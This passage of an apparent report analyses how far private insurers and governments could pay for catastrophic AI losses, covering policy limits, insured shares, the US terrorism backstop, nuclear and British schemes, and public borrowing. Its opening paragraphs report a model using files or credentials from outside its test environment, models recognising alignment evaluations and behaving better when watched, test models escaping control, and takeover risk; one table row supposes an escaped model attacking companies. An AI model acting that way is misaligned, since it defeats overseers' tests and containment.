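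Experts disagree most about losing control of AI. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

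That is a large improvement, but a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Low rates of bad behavior in such tests are therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 show that models can get past some controls, but they are far from showing that a model could kill large numbers of people or resist a determined effort to shut it down.

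### Why a large loss says nothing about its probability

None of this evidence gives a probability that an insurer could use to set a price. It also doesn't affect the dollar figures above, which assume that the disaster happens, regardless of how likely it is.

Multiplying a disaster's probability by its cost gives an expected loss, which is useful for setting premiums and deciding how much to spend on prevention. But expected loss can hide the size of the loss if the disaster happens, which matters most for capital. Suppose one type of disaster kills 10,000 people and has a 10% chance of happening each year, while another kills 1 million and has a 0.1% chance. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of $14.1 billion at $14.1 million per death. If they happen, the first costs $141 billion and the second costs $14.1 trillion.

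In its pandemic scenario, Lloyd's estimates an average loss of $13.6 trillion if the pandemic happens. The expected loss over the next five years, which accounts for the probability of a pandemic, is $396 billion, implying a chance of about 3%. A company that set aside $396 billion would have far more than it needed in most five-year periods, but far too little if the pandemic happened.

### Where the arithmetic stops having meaning

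The value of a statistical life is based on people's choices about small risks, and it becomes less credible as the risk grows. Dividing the cost of each death toll by the US population of roughly 340 million gives the amount the average person would supposedly pay to avoid it.

| US deaths | Average person's risk | Implied payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 34,000 | $415 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | $41,500 |
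| 10 million | 1 in 34 | $415,000 |

Most people could pay $415. The payment in the middle row is about half of one year's economic output per person, which would be painful but imaginable if spread over several years. The payment in the last row is almost five years of output, which most people could not raise however much they wanted to avoid the risk. The $141 trillion for 10 million deaths therefore indicates that the loss would be immense, but it is not an amount that people could pay.

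Compensation reaches practical limits earlier. The September 11 fund took 33 months to decide about 5,600 successful claims, and it offered claimants individual meetings and hearings. At that pace, processing claims for a million deaths would take about 500 years. A government could hire more staff or pay every family the same amount, but the payments would then be a welfare program, and past court awards would be of little use in estimating the cost.

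The speed of the disaster would matter as much as the number of deaths. Covid-19 killed about a million Americans over more than two years, and courts, banks and insurers kept working throughout. The same number of deaths in one month, or in one region without power, might stop courts from hearing cases and insurers from handling claims. Even the estimates for 1 million deaths would then be a poor guide to what people actually received.

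Compensation for 10 million deaths would total $53 trillion, while the US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. A government could create the money to pay this, but an economy that had just lost many of its workers could not produce enough goods for families to buy with it. Prices would rise until the awards were worth much less than their face value.

Legal liability stops working for risks to human survival. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme version of the judgment-proof problem, in which the party at fault can't pay for the harm it causes. Insurers and governments usually solve the problem by paying in that party's place, but Trout notes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

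At $14.1 million per person, the deaths of the whole US population would amount to a loss of about $4,800 trillion, or 160 years of US output. The insured loss would be zero, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Insurers' payments would therefore rise with the death toll only up to some point between 10,000 deaths and the death of everyone, and then fall.

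## Finding the severity at which private insurance runs out

Private insurance runs out when insurers owe more than they can pay. To find the economic loss at which this happens, we need K, the amount insurers can pay, and s, the insured share of the loss:

s = losses that are covered, legally owed and within limits ÷ economic loss

Insurers owe s times the economic loss, so they owe K when the economic loss is K/s. We call this the critical economic loss.

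K has no single value, because in the response function insurers pay a shrinking share of each extra dollar of loss. After a $200 billion insured loss, US insurers would pay about $185 billion from capital and leave about $15 billion unpaid. The unpaid part grows quickly with larger losses, so $185 billion is a reasonable K for an industry that still pays most of what it owes. If insurance covers half of the economic loss, roughly as it did for natural catastrophes in 2025, the critical loss is $370 billion. If insurance covers 10%, the critical loss is $1.85 trillion, and at 2% it is $9.25 trillion. The critical loss therefore depends at least as much on the insured share as on the industry's capital.

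We can estimate s by working through the three conditions in turn. Suppose an AI failure costs $100 billion. Customers have policies that cover $40 billion of that, courts find that insurers owe $30 billion of the $40 billion, and $10 billion of the $30 billion is within the policies' limits. The insured share, s, is then 10%.

The legal condition is probably the hardest to predict. In testimony to the US Senate, Kalinich (2025) of Aon asked who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake: its developer, the company that deployed it or the person who set its parameters. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* raises the separate question of whether a loss from an agent's own actions triggers a cyber policy.

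The answer to Kalinich's question also changes which policy limits apply. If courts hold one developer liable for harm at 10,000 companies, its insurers owe at most the few hundred million dollars of cover it has bought, whereas 10,000 separate limits are available if each company is held liable to its own customers. Bolivar reports that legal and regulatory changes are shifting responsibility toward the companies that use AI, which would raise the insured share of the loss.

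### One $400 million loss and 10,000 losses at once

Aon's Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a mistake by a single AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* gives the single loss as $400 million or $500 million, caused by an AI agent malfunctioning at one company. Visavadia (2026), in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, reported that Aon was still warning of systemic losses from failures at large technology providers in November 2026.

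Neither version gives the size of each of the 10,000 losses. If each were also $400 million, the total economic loss would be $4 trillion, but insurers would owe far less because of policy limits. Specialist AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The table assumes that each of the 10,000 companies has one valid policy with no deductible.

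| Loss per company | Economic loss | Insured loss with $5 million limits | Insured share | Insured loss with $50 million limits | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50 billion | $50 billion | 100% | $50 billion | 100% |
| $50 million | $500 billion | $50 billion | 10% | $500 billion | 100% |
| $400 million | $4 trillion | $50 billion | 1.25% | $500 billion | 12.5% |

Once every company has reached its limit, the total insurers owe stops growing, however bad the event becomes. Each doubling of the economic loss then halves the insured share. With $5 million limits, insurers never owe more than $50 billion. That is well below K, so insurers can still pay when every company has used up its coverage, and there is no critical economic loss. Higher limits protect customers better but put insurers in more danger. With $50 million limits, insurers owe $185 billion when the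 average company has lost $18.5 million.

Published scenarios mostly show the same decline, but limits aren't the only cause. In *Business Blackout*, the insured share falls from 9% to 7% as the blackout lengthens from two weeks to four. Insurers pay about a third of the direct losses in all three versions, so the share falls mainly because indirect losses, which few policies cover, grow faster. The share can also increase at first. In the scenario where malicious software spreads by email, it rises from 12% in the mildest version to 14% in the worst, perhaps because more companies' losses exceed their deductibles and waiting periods.

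US insurers could pay a $50 billion loss, which is about 4% of their surplus and close to what the Los Angeles fires cost them. But if a $500 billion loss fell on them the way past losses have, they would pay about $380 billion from capital and leave about $120 billion unpaid.

So Aon's claim is true of the industry's capital only if policy limits are near the top of today's range, but it could still be true of the insurers that sell this cover. If ten companies had sold all the $5 million policies, each would owe $5 billion, a loss that a specialist insurer might not survive.

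Premiums would not help much. PYMNTS reports that the most expensive policies cost several hundred thousand dollars a year. If a $50 million policy cost $400,000 a year, 10,000 of them would bring in $4 billion a year, and a $500 billion loss would equal 125 years of premiums. Insurers are unlikely to sell that much cover at that price for a failure that could hit many policyholders at once.

The totals could also be higher than the table shows, because a company often has several policies. Suppose a bad update gives each of the 10,000 companies valid claims under its cyber, property, professional liability and directors' policies, each with a $5 million limit. Insurers would then owe up to $200 billion instead of $50 billion.

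### Comparing losses and capital from the same place

The $185 billion is what US insurers could pay, but a large AI provider has customers all over the world. Suppose insurers owe $500 billion worldwide, including $200 billion under policies from US insurers. US insurers would leave about $15 billion of their $200 billion unpaid. Comparing the full $500 billion with US capital would wrongly put the unpaid amount at about $120 billion. Foreign insurers owe the other $300 billion, and nobody can say how much of it they could pay without knowing their total capital.

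The opposite mistake is to compare a US loss with worldwide reinsurance capital, which also backs coverage of earthquakes in Japan and storms in Europe.

Foreign reinsurers would pay part of a US loss. If they paid a quarter of the claims, an insured loss of about $267 billion would leave US insurers with a net loss of $200 billion. The estimates below assume that US insurers bear the whole loss, so they somewhat understate how large a purely American disaster insurers could cover.

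### Four points at which insurance could fail

Insurance can fail customers long before the industry runs out of capital. The ranges below are rough, and the order in which different kinds of failure occur as losses grow can depend on who sold the policies.

| What happens | Insured loss at which it starts | Assumptions behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses exceed their limits | $20 billion to $500 billion | 10,000 customers with limits of $2 million (low) or $50 million (high) |
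| Insurers withdraw cover afterward | $3 billion to $130 billion | A loss like NotPetya (low) or one equal to the same share of surplus as September 11 (high) |
| Many insurers fail | $60 billion to $300 billion | Insurers with 30% of the capital sold all the policies (low), or losses are spread as in the past (high) |
| The industry uses up its capital | $1.2 trillion to more than $3 trillion | Every insurer's loss matches its capital (low), or losses are spread as in the past (high) |

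**Losses above the limits.** The table shows total losses for the whole event, but a single company can exceed the limit of a specialist AI policy by losing only $2 million to $50 million. The insurer has not failed in that case, because it has paid everything it promised.

The size of a loss is a poor predictor of whether insurers will withdraw cover, and surprise seems to matter more. NotPetya cost insurers only about $3 billion, but Lloyd's then required underwriters in its market to state whether property reinsurance covered cyber risks. Insurers widely stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, which cost about 10% of US insurers' surplus, a share that would now be about $130 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost a larger share of surplus, but insurers did not withdraw cover on a similar scale.

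Insurers might restrict coverage before a loss occurs. An opinion piece, Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), argues that AI tools for finding software flaws could make some cyber risks hard to insure, because attackers could exploit the same flaw at many companies at almost the same time. It predicts that insurers would then withdraw or charge prohibitive prices. Insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, before any AI catastrophe had happened, which fits this prediction.

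Trout and colleagues put the limit of private insurance near this level. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. Their rule of thumb is that events with losses above $50 billion are nearly uninsurable. That is much too low as an estimate of what insurers' capital can absorb. Insurers paid $93 billion for the 2017 hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, and were still selling hurricane cover in 2018. The $50 billion figure makes more sense as a guide to how much unfamiliar, correlated risk insurers will knowingly accept.

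**Failure of many insurers.** Widespread failure has no standard definition, so the table uses the point at which insurers leave more than about a tenth of catastrophe claims unpaid. According to the response function, they would leave about 8% unpaid after a $200 billion loss and 13% after a $300 billion loss. By an older estimate, a $100 billion catastrophe in 1997 would have bankrupted 136 companies. A loss equal to the same share of today's surplus would be about $340 billion, which is a similar level.

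The low end of the range assumes that only some insurers sold the affected policies. If insurers with 30% of the industry's capital had sold them all, and otherwise resembled the rest of the industry, a $60 billion loss would hurt them as much as a $200 billion loss would hurt the whole industry. The range would be lower still if even fewer companies had sold the policies.

If every insurer's losses were proportional to its capital, the companies in the 2023 sample could pay $1.2 trillion before all failing at once. With a more realistic spread of losses, they would still have about $720 billion of capital after an $800 billion loss. As total insured losses rise from $600 billion to $800 billion, they pay only 30 cents of each extra dollar. Even if that rate never fell, using up the remaining $720 billion would take another $2.4 trillion of insured losses, for a total of $3.2 trillion.

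Complete exhaustion of capital is therefore the wrong test for whether insurance has run out, because policyholders would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars in unpaid claims while some insurers remained financially healthy.

### Economic losses from $10 billion to $10 trillion

The table below applies the method to four sizes of loss. The insured shares come from different events:

- 30% for $10 billion, as with NotPetya
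- 13% for $100 billion, the middle of the range in the email scenario
- 7% for $1 trillion, as in the worst version of *Business Blackout*
- 2% for $10 trillion, which is a guess

Past disasters suggest very different insured shares for the $10 trillion loss. Covid-19 claims were about 0.25% of the pandemic's cost to the United States. But if a disaster killed a million people and insurers paid as much per death as they did after September 11, they would owe about 8.5% of the value of the lives lost.

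The last three columns change the assumptions. In the first two, courts side with policyholders in the main disputes, which doubles the insured loss. In the last, a fall in the markets has also cut insurers' capital by 10%.

| Economic loss | Insured share | Insured loss | Unpaid | Insured loss if policyholders win in court | Unpaid | Unpaid if capital also falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
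| $10 billion | 30% | $3 billion | Under $1 billion | $6 billion | Under $1 billion | Under $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 13% | $13 billion | Under $1 billion | $26 billion | Under $1 billion | Under $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 7% | $70 billion | About $1 billion | $140 billion | $7 billion | $8 billion |
| $10 trillion | 2% | $200 billion | $15 billion | $400 billion | $77 billion | $87 billion |

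In every row, the uninsured loss is far larger than the claims that insurers fail to pay. After the $10 trillion loss, failed insurers leave $15 billion of claims unpaid, while households and businesses bear $9.8 trillion in uninsured losses. Doubling insurers' capital would therefore help victims very little. Victims would gain more from wider cover and higher limits, up to the point where insurers could no longer pay.

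The insured share, which depends on the kind of disaster, affects the result most. If AI caused $1 trillion of mainly physical damage, and insurers covered 49% of it as they did with natural catastrophes in 2025, they would owe $490 billion and leave about $115 billion of that unpaid. With the 7% share in the table, they would leave about $1 billion unpaid. At the high end for mass deaths, insurers would owe 8.5% of $10 trillion, or $850 billion, of which property-casualty insurers could pay only about $500 billion. This overstates the property-casualty insurers' shortfall, because life insurers would owe part of the $850 billion.

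Doubling the insured loss is a simple assumption, but court decisions could easily change the loss by that much. In the worst version of the scenario in *Business Blackout*, more than a third of the insured loss depends on courts treating burned-out generators as fire damage. PYMNTS notes that courts haven't settled how broadly AI exclusions apply. If insurers won the main disputes and the insured loss halved, they would owe $100 billion after the $10 trillion disaster and pay nearly all of it.

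Policyholders who won in court would also do so only after years of litigation. Until then, insurers wouldn't know whether they owed $200 billion or $400 billion, but they would still have to decide how much new business they could afford to take on.

**A fall in investments.** The 10% fall has precedents in data from Desjardins and Dionne, which show that US insurers' capital fell by 10% in 2008 and by 7% in 2022. It fell by 14% between 1999 and 2002, when insurers paid claims for September 11 and also lost money on their shares. The database scenario, in which share prices are 27% below forecast, would cost insurers about 5% of their cash and investments. If those holdings are roughly equal to the $2.3 trillion of reserves and surplus, the loss would be $115 billion, or 9% of surplus.

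By a simple adjustment, if insurers had 10% less capital, a $400 billion loss would strain them as much as a $444 billion loss would at full capital, and they would pay 90% of what they would have paid on that larger loss. They would therefore pay $313 billion, and the unpaid amount would rise from $77 billion to $87 billion. With 25% less capital, it would rise to about $103 billion.

These increases are fairly small because most of the unpaid claims are at insurers that would have failed anyway. But a market fall would also make it harder for weakened insurers to raise new money, and the adjustment doesn't account for this. Reinsurance News reports that Kalinich has described an even worse combination, in which AI causes job losses, volatile markets and a cascade of liability claims at the same time.

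### Policies that limits and exclusions may not contain

Some kinds of policy have no overall dollar limit to protect the insurer. The most important in the United States is workers' compensation, which pays for injuries and deaths at work regardless of fault. The insurer promises to pay whatever benefits state law requires. It generally can't exclude a particular cause of injury, such as terrorism, and there is no obvious reason states would treat AI differently.

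The early estimate of $2 billion in workers' compensation claims from September 11 works out at about $0.7 million for each person killed, or about $1.25 million today. The figure is imprecise because the claims include injuries and some of the dead were not at work. At $1.25 million per death, an explosion at an AI-controlled plant that killed 5,000 workers would lead to about $6 billion in claims, and one insurer might have to pay all of it. Claims would reach $185 billion at about 150,000 deaths.

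No industrial accident is likely to kill that many people at work, but a pandemic might. Families would normally have to show that the victim caught the disease on the job. If a million people died and a tenth of the deaths counted as work-related, workers' compensation insurers would owe $125 billion. A law that presumed more infections were work-related could multiply that. Insurers would have to pay these claims even if they had put AI exclusions in all their other policies.

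Life insurance policies limit the payout to the death benefit, but insurers normally pay that in full whatever the cause of death. If a million people died with an average of $200,000 of cover, life insurers would owe $200 billion. They hold their own capital, so this wouldn't directly reduce K. They have already reserved part of the money, and they would save on annuities if many of the victims were retired.

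The connection is the large European reinsurers, which cover lives as well as property. After a disaster with many deaths, they might have less money for property claims just when US insurers needed it.

Insurers can also owe more than their policy limits because many US liability policies pay for the customer's legal defense on top of the limit. If 10,000 companies with such policies each spent $1 million on lawyers, insurers would owe another $10 billion, even if the companies won every case.

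### Claims that arrive over many years

A $200 billion loss from lawsuits, spread evenly over ten years, costs insurers $20 billion a year, compared with the $150.6 billion they earned in the United States in 2025. If their investments earn 4% a year, they need only about $162 billion at the start to make all the payments.

Slow payment of claims raises K less than it seems to, because insurers must reserve for the whole loss as soon as they expect it. US accounting rules mostly don't let them reduce that reserve for future investment income. An insurer with $4 billion of capital that expects lawsuits to cost it $5 billion over ten years is insolvent as soon as it makes that estimate. The response function already counts losses this way, so it treats slow and fast claims alike.

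Insurers can bear a loss more easily when they discover it gradually. If they add $20 billion to their reserves each year for ten years, they can pay for the additions out of profits and raise prices as they go. Most of them would probably survive, even though the same $200 billion loss would bankrupt some if it came all at once.

But a slow disaster can also cost insurers much more, because policy limits reset each year. Trout and colleagues explain that a limit usually applies to all claims for one policy period, typically a year. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model harms people for five years before anyone notices, and the companies' policies cover harm done in the policy year, whenever the lawsuit comes. Each of the 10,000 companies with a $5 million limit can then use five limits instead of one, and insurers owe up to $250 billion instead of $50 billion. With $50 million limits, they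 would owe up to $2.5 trillion.

Trout and colleagues think AI is less prone to this problem than toxic chemicals were, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and hidden flaws don't last long. That is a good argument about software vulnerabilities, but a weaker one about harm that has already happened. A developer can fix a model that gave bad advice about medicines, but patients who followed the advice may not become ill for years.

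Changes in the law can also cause slow losses, without any flaw in the technology. Trout and colleagues note that the US liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected shifts in legal doctrine. A ruling that made companies liable for their AI agents' past mistakes would apply to policies already sold, at premiums insurers could no longer change. By then, insurers might also have paid much of the profit from those years to shareholders.

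## Testing how much governments could pay

After a $10 trillion AI disaster, insurers would pay a few hundred billion dollars at most, and many of the people left with the remaining losses would turn to their governments. Governments have promised very little of this money in advance, and only for certain causes of loss. The amount promised depends on the wording of a few laws. Governments could raise far more by taxing and borrowing, and how much a state could raise depends on its economy and its lenders.

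### One loss through the US terrorism program

The government backstop most likely to matter in the United States is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers withdrew terrorism cover. A backstop is a government's promise, made before an event, to pay losses above a set amount. Under the program, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, and the Treasury shares the losses from any attack it certifies as terrorism.

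The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the program's current rules. The Treasury pays nothing until the industry's insured losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer also bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% of losses and the insurer pays 20%.

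Suppose an insurer collected $10 billion of eligible premiums last year and owes $7 billion after an attack. It pays the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $3 billion, and the Treasury pays the other $4 billion.

For the whole industry, the split depends on which insurers sold the policies. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so insurers' deductibles for 2026 total about $65 billion. The table shows how a $100 billion insured loss in 2026 would be split.

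| Who pays | Loss spread in proportion to premiums | Loss falls on insurers with 30% of premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $65.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Insurers, 20% of the rest | $6.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Treasury, 80% of the rest | $27.7 billion | $64.3 billion |
| Amount the Treasury must later collect from policyholders | None | $32 billion |

The last row shows recoupment. If insurers have paid less than a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must recover 140% of the gap through a surcharge on all eligible commercial policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover. In the right-hand column, insurers have paid $35.7 billion, so the gap is $23 billion and the surcharge raises $32 billion. In the left-hand column, insurers have paid more than the threshold, so the Treasury can choose whether to recover anything.

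The program caps combined payments by insurers and the Treasury at $100 billion a year. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing for losses above that cap. If an attack caused $250 billion in losses, policyholders would be short $150 billion unless Congress voted for more. If it caused $200 billion, they would receive $100 billion, although US insurers could pay about $185 billion of that loss from their own capital. The cap protects insurers and taxpayers at the policyholders' expense. It is also small compared with the cover insurers have sold. In a 2025 Treasury survey, 147 insurers reported cyber policies for 2024 with combined limits of $1.94 trillion, though many losses under those policies would not be eligible for the program.

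### Whether an AI event would qualify

The program pays only for deliberate attacks. Before it pays, the Treasury secretary must consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security and find that one or more people committed an act that was violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. The act must have caused damage in the United States, with limited exceptions for aircraft, ships and US missions abroad. It must also have been part of an effort to coerce the population or the government.

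| AI event | Would it qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to shut down a power grid | Probably | They intend to coerce |
| Criminals use AI to extort money from thousands of firms | Probably not | They want money |
| A faulty model update wrecks machinery | No | Nobody intended harm |
| A model escapes its developer's control and attacks companies | Probably not | The law requires an individual to have acted |
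| A foreign state attacks with AI | Possibly | It depends on motive and on whether Congress has declared war |

These are readings of the statute, which no court has applied to AI. The Treasury has never certified an attack. Investigators might need months to identify an attacker, and until then insurers would not know whether the Treasury would share their losses.

Even if an attack were certified, the program would not cover some AI losses. Eligible insurance includes commercial property, general liability, workers' compensation and some cyber cover, but excludes professional liability, which provides some of the silent coverage for AI.

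In 2026 the Treasury asked insurers what they would owe after an event resembling an AI catastrophe, a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Their answers add up to about $14.6 billion, of which the Treasury would pay $4.8 billion. Cyber claims make up roughly $12.9 billion of the total, about eight times as much as property damage and workers' injuries combined. Because insurers' payments would be below the threshold, the Treasury would later collect about $6.8 billion from commercial policyholders, about $2 billion more than it paid. The exercise left out small insurers and liability claims, so the real loss could be larger.

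In the Ashburn attack, the Treasury would pay 48% of captive insurers' losses, compared with 26% for larger domestic insurers. An insurer's deductible depends on its premiums, so a captive with low premiums and high limits would start receiving federal money after a relatively small loss. If an AI developer paid its captive $50 million a year for $1 billion of eligible cover, and a certified attack used up the whole limit, the captive's deductible would be $10 million and the Treasury would pay $792 million. This federal money would be available only for terrorism losses.

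The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that terrorism is probably a small part of the risk that companies buy cyber insurance to cover. It wants a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber losses. Such a program could cover losses from an AI-assisted attack by criminals, which the federal terrorism insurance program probably would not cover.

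The federal terrorism insurance program expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension without opposition on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House bill also changes how the Treasury certifies an attack. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, according to Recamara (2026), in *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*. If they don't agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again. As the Treasury's June report describes them, neither bill changes how insurers and the government split the losses.

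### One loss through the nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at nuclear power plants and would not apply to AI failures elsewhere. Unlike the terrorism program, it applies whether or not anyone meant to cause harm, so it would cover a reactor accident caused by an AI control system.

Trout and colleagues describe three layers of payment, in which insurers pay about $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about $13 billion, and then the government pays. The industry's layer is now roughly $15 billion. Since the regulator's 2023 adjustment for inflation, operators can owe up to about $158 million for each of about 95 reactors after an accident at any plant.

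Suppose a nuclear accident causes $50 billion of harm to the public. Insurers pay the first $0.5 billion and the operators pay $15 billion, which leaves $34.5 billion uncovered. The law limits each reactor's contribution to about $25 million a year, so collecting the operators' $15 billion would take more than six years, and someone would have to lend victims the money in the meantime. A loss of this size is plausible, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion.

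For commercial reactors, the government's layer is not guaranteed. The act limits what the industry owes and commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but it sets aside no money. Congress could pay all of the $34.5 billion, pay part of it, or take years to decide. Claims have never reached even the operators' layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

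Congress has kept renewing the act, most recently through 2065, although Cutler and Zeckhauser wrote in 1999 that it was no longer in effect.

### Britain's version of a terrorism backstop

Britain's Pool Re, a reinsurer that insurers own jointly, was founded in 1993 after bombings in London led private insurers to stop covering terrorism. Insurers pay it premiums in advance, which have built up a fund of several billion pounds. If a disaster uses up the fund and Pool Re's own reinsurance, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs to pay valid claims. Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums, but it has never had to borrow.

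This design has no equivalent of the $100 billion cap, so victims depend less on a vote after the event. But for a very large loss, the loan would in effect be a grant. If Pool Re had to borrow £23 billion and could repay £300 million a year, repayment would take 77 years without interest. At 4%, the interest alone would be £920 million a year, so the debt would keep growing.

Since 2018 Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberattacks by terrorists, which could include attacks that use AI, but it would pay nothing for an accident. Many countries have the same gap. Cutler and Zeckhauser list eight national schemes, covering natural disasters, terrorism, war damage or riots, and none of those categories includes a faulty software update.

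### How a state can pay more than it has promised

None of these limits stops a government from paying more after a disaster. According to Cutler and Zeckhauser, a state can bear losses that would ruin insurers because it can spread them over more people than the market has investors, and over more time.

An insurer mostly has to raise its money before the disaster. In one example, an insurer that wanted reserves of ten times an ordinary year's losses would have to charge customers an extra 50% for 20 years. If the disaster came in year 7, it would have only about a third of the money. A government can borrow what it needs after the disaster and tax people for decades afterward, including people who were not yet working at the time.

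Suppose a disaster costs one million American families $3 million each, or $3 trillion in total. Hardly any of them could bear that loss. If the government borrowed the money at 4% and repaid it over 30 years, the repayments would be about $173 billion a year, or $1,300 for each US household. Most households could pay that, though it would be a heavy tax.

Covid-19 provides the best evidence that a government can raise such sums quickly. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion of relief in 2020 and 2021, more than a fifth of one year's output at the time and over 100 times what insurers paid in pandemic claims worldwide. Most of the money replaced lost income, through checks to households, unemployment benefits and support for businesses. The government's main payment to families for deaths was up to $9,000 each for funeral costs, compared with average compensation of about $5.3 million in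 today's money after the September 11 attacks. The pandemic therefore shows that Congress can raise trillions of dollars to support the economy, but not that it would compensate victims in full.

Bank rescues are weaker evidence of how much governments could pay, because governments often get the money back. In 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion for troubled banks and other companies. The Treasury paid out about $440 billion, largely in exchange for shares and other assets, and the final cost was around $30 billion. A government that compensates people for destroyed factories or the deaths of relatives gets no assets it can sell later to recover the money.

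### Losses of 1%, 10% and 50% of US output

The US government owes outside lenders about as much as the economy produces in a year, so the calculation below uses $30 trillion for both. It assumes the government borrows the entire cost of the disaster and that tax revenue stays at about $5 trillion a year.

| Loss as a share of output | Amount borrowed | Debt relative to output afterward | Extra interest a year at 4% | Share of tax revenue | Extra interest a year at 8% |
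|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 billion | 101% | $12 billion | 0.2% | $24 billion |
| 10% | $3 trillion | 110% | $120 billion | 2.4% | $240 billion |
| 50% | $15 trillion | 150% | $600 billion | 12% | $1.2 trillion |

The first loss is larger than any insured disaster on record, but it would barely change the government's finances. The second is smaller than pandemic relief spending. The third would be hard to bear but does not look impossible, since Japan has carried a larger debt relative to its economy for years.

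A government doesn't have to repay its debt, as long as lenders replace the loans that fall due. To stop the debt from growing faster than the economy, it needs a budget balance before interest of roughly

b = (i − g) × d

where b is the surplus as a share of output, i is the average interest rate, g is the growth rate of the economy including inflation, and d is the debt relative to output. If interest and growth are both 4%, the required surplus is zero however large the debt is. If the interest rate rises to 6% while growth stays at 4%, a government with debt of 150% of output needs a surplus of 3%, or $900 billion a year.

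The United States runs a deficit of nearly 3% of output before interest, so it would have to raise taxes or cut spending by almost 6% of output. That is around $1.8 trillion a year, more than a third of its revenue. The danger in the third row comes mostly from a rise in the interest rate on the whole debt. About a third of US government debt falls due within a year, so higher rates would quickly increase the government's interest payments.

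### The same losses in a small state

Suppose a country produces $50 billion a year, owes 60% of that and collects $20 billion in taxes. It borrows in a currency it can't create, such as the dollar or, for a eurozone member, the euro. Lenders charge it 4% interest after a small loss, 6% after a medium one and 10% after a very large one.

| Loss as a share of output | Amount borrowed | Debt relative to output afterward | Extra interest a year | Share of tax revenue |
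|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | 61% | $20 million | 0.1% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 70% | $300 million | 1.5% |
| 50% | $25 billion | 110% | $2.5 billion | 12.5% |

The shares are close to those for the United States despite the higher interest rates, because this country collects 40% of its output in taxes, compared with about 17% for the US government. But a 50% loss is far more likely there, because it would take only $25 billion of damage, which one failed supplier of software to banks or ports might cause. The same amount is about seven hours' output for the United States. Once the country had also refinanced its older loans at 10%, it would pay $5.5 billion a year in interest on all its debt, more than a quarter of its tax revenue.

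Rescuing Ireland's banks after 2008 cost about €64 billion, roughly 40% of the country's yearly output. By late 2010 investors were demanding more than 9% interest on ten-year loans, and Ireland borrowed €67.5 billion from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund. The rescue worked because these lenders were in better shape than Ireland. If an AI failure hit a small state and its potential lenders at once, the state might find nobody able to help. The fund can lend about $1 trillion in total, less than 1% of the world's yearly output.

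### Limits that borrowing can't remove

Cutler and Zeckhauser wrote that a state's ability to borrow or tax for a cataclysm "depends only on political capabilities". That claim seems right for the disasters they had in mind, such as a $100 billion earthquake, but too strong for the largest AI scenarios.

**A smaller economy.** The US table assumes that the disaster leaves output and tax revenue unchanged. If the 50% loss also shrank the economy by a fifth, debt of $45 trillion would be 188% of output instead of 150%. The government already pays about $1 trillion a year in interest. With 4% interest on the new debt, that would rise to $1.6 trillion, or 40% of the $4 trillion in revenue it would still collect. An AI disaster could reduce tax revenue particularly sharply, because AI investment has driven much of recent growth. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies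 would spend $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, more than 1% of US output, and some of that spending would stop if confidence in AI collapsed.

A government that borrows in its own currency can always create money to pay its debts, so the United States never has to default the way Ireland might have. But creating money can cause inflation. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve bought about $3 trillion of US government debt, which helped keep interest rates low. Inflation then reached 9% in mid-2022. Economists still disagree about how much of it came from relief spending and how much from shortages and the war in Ukraine.

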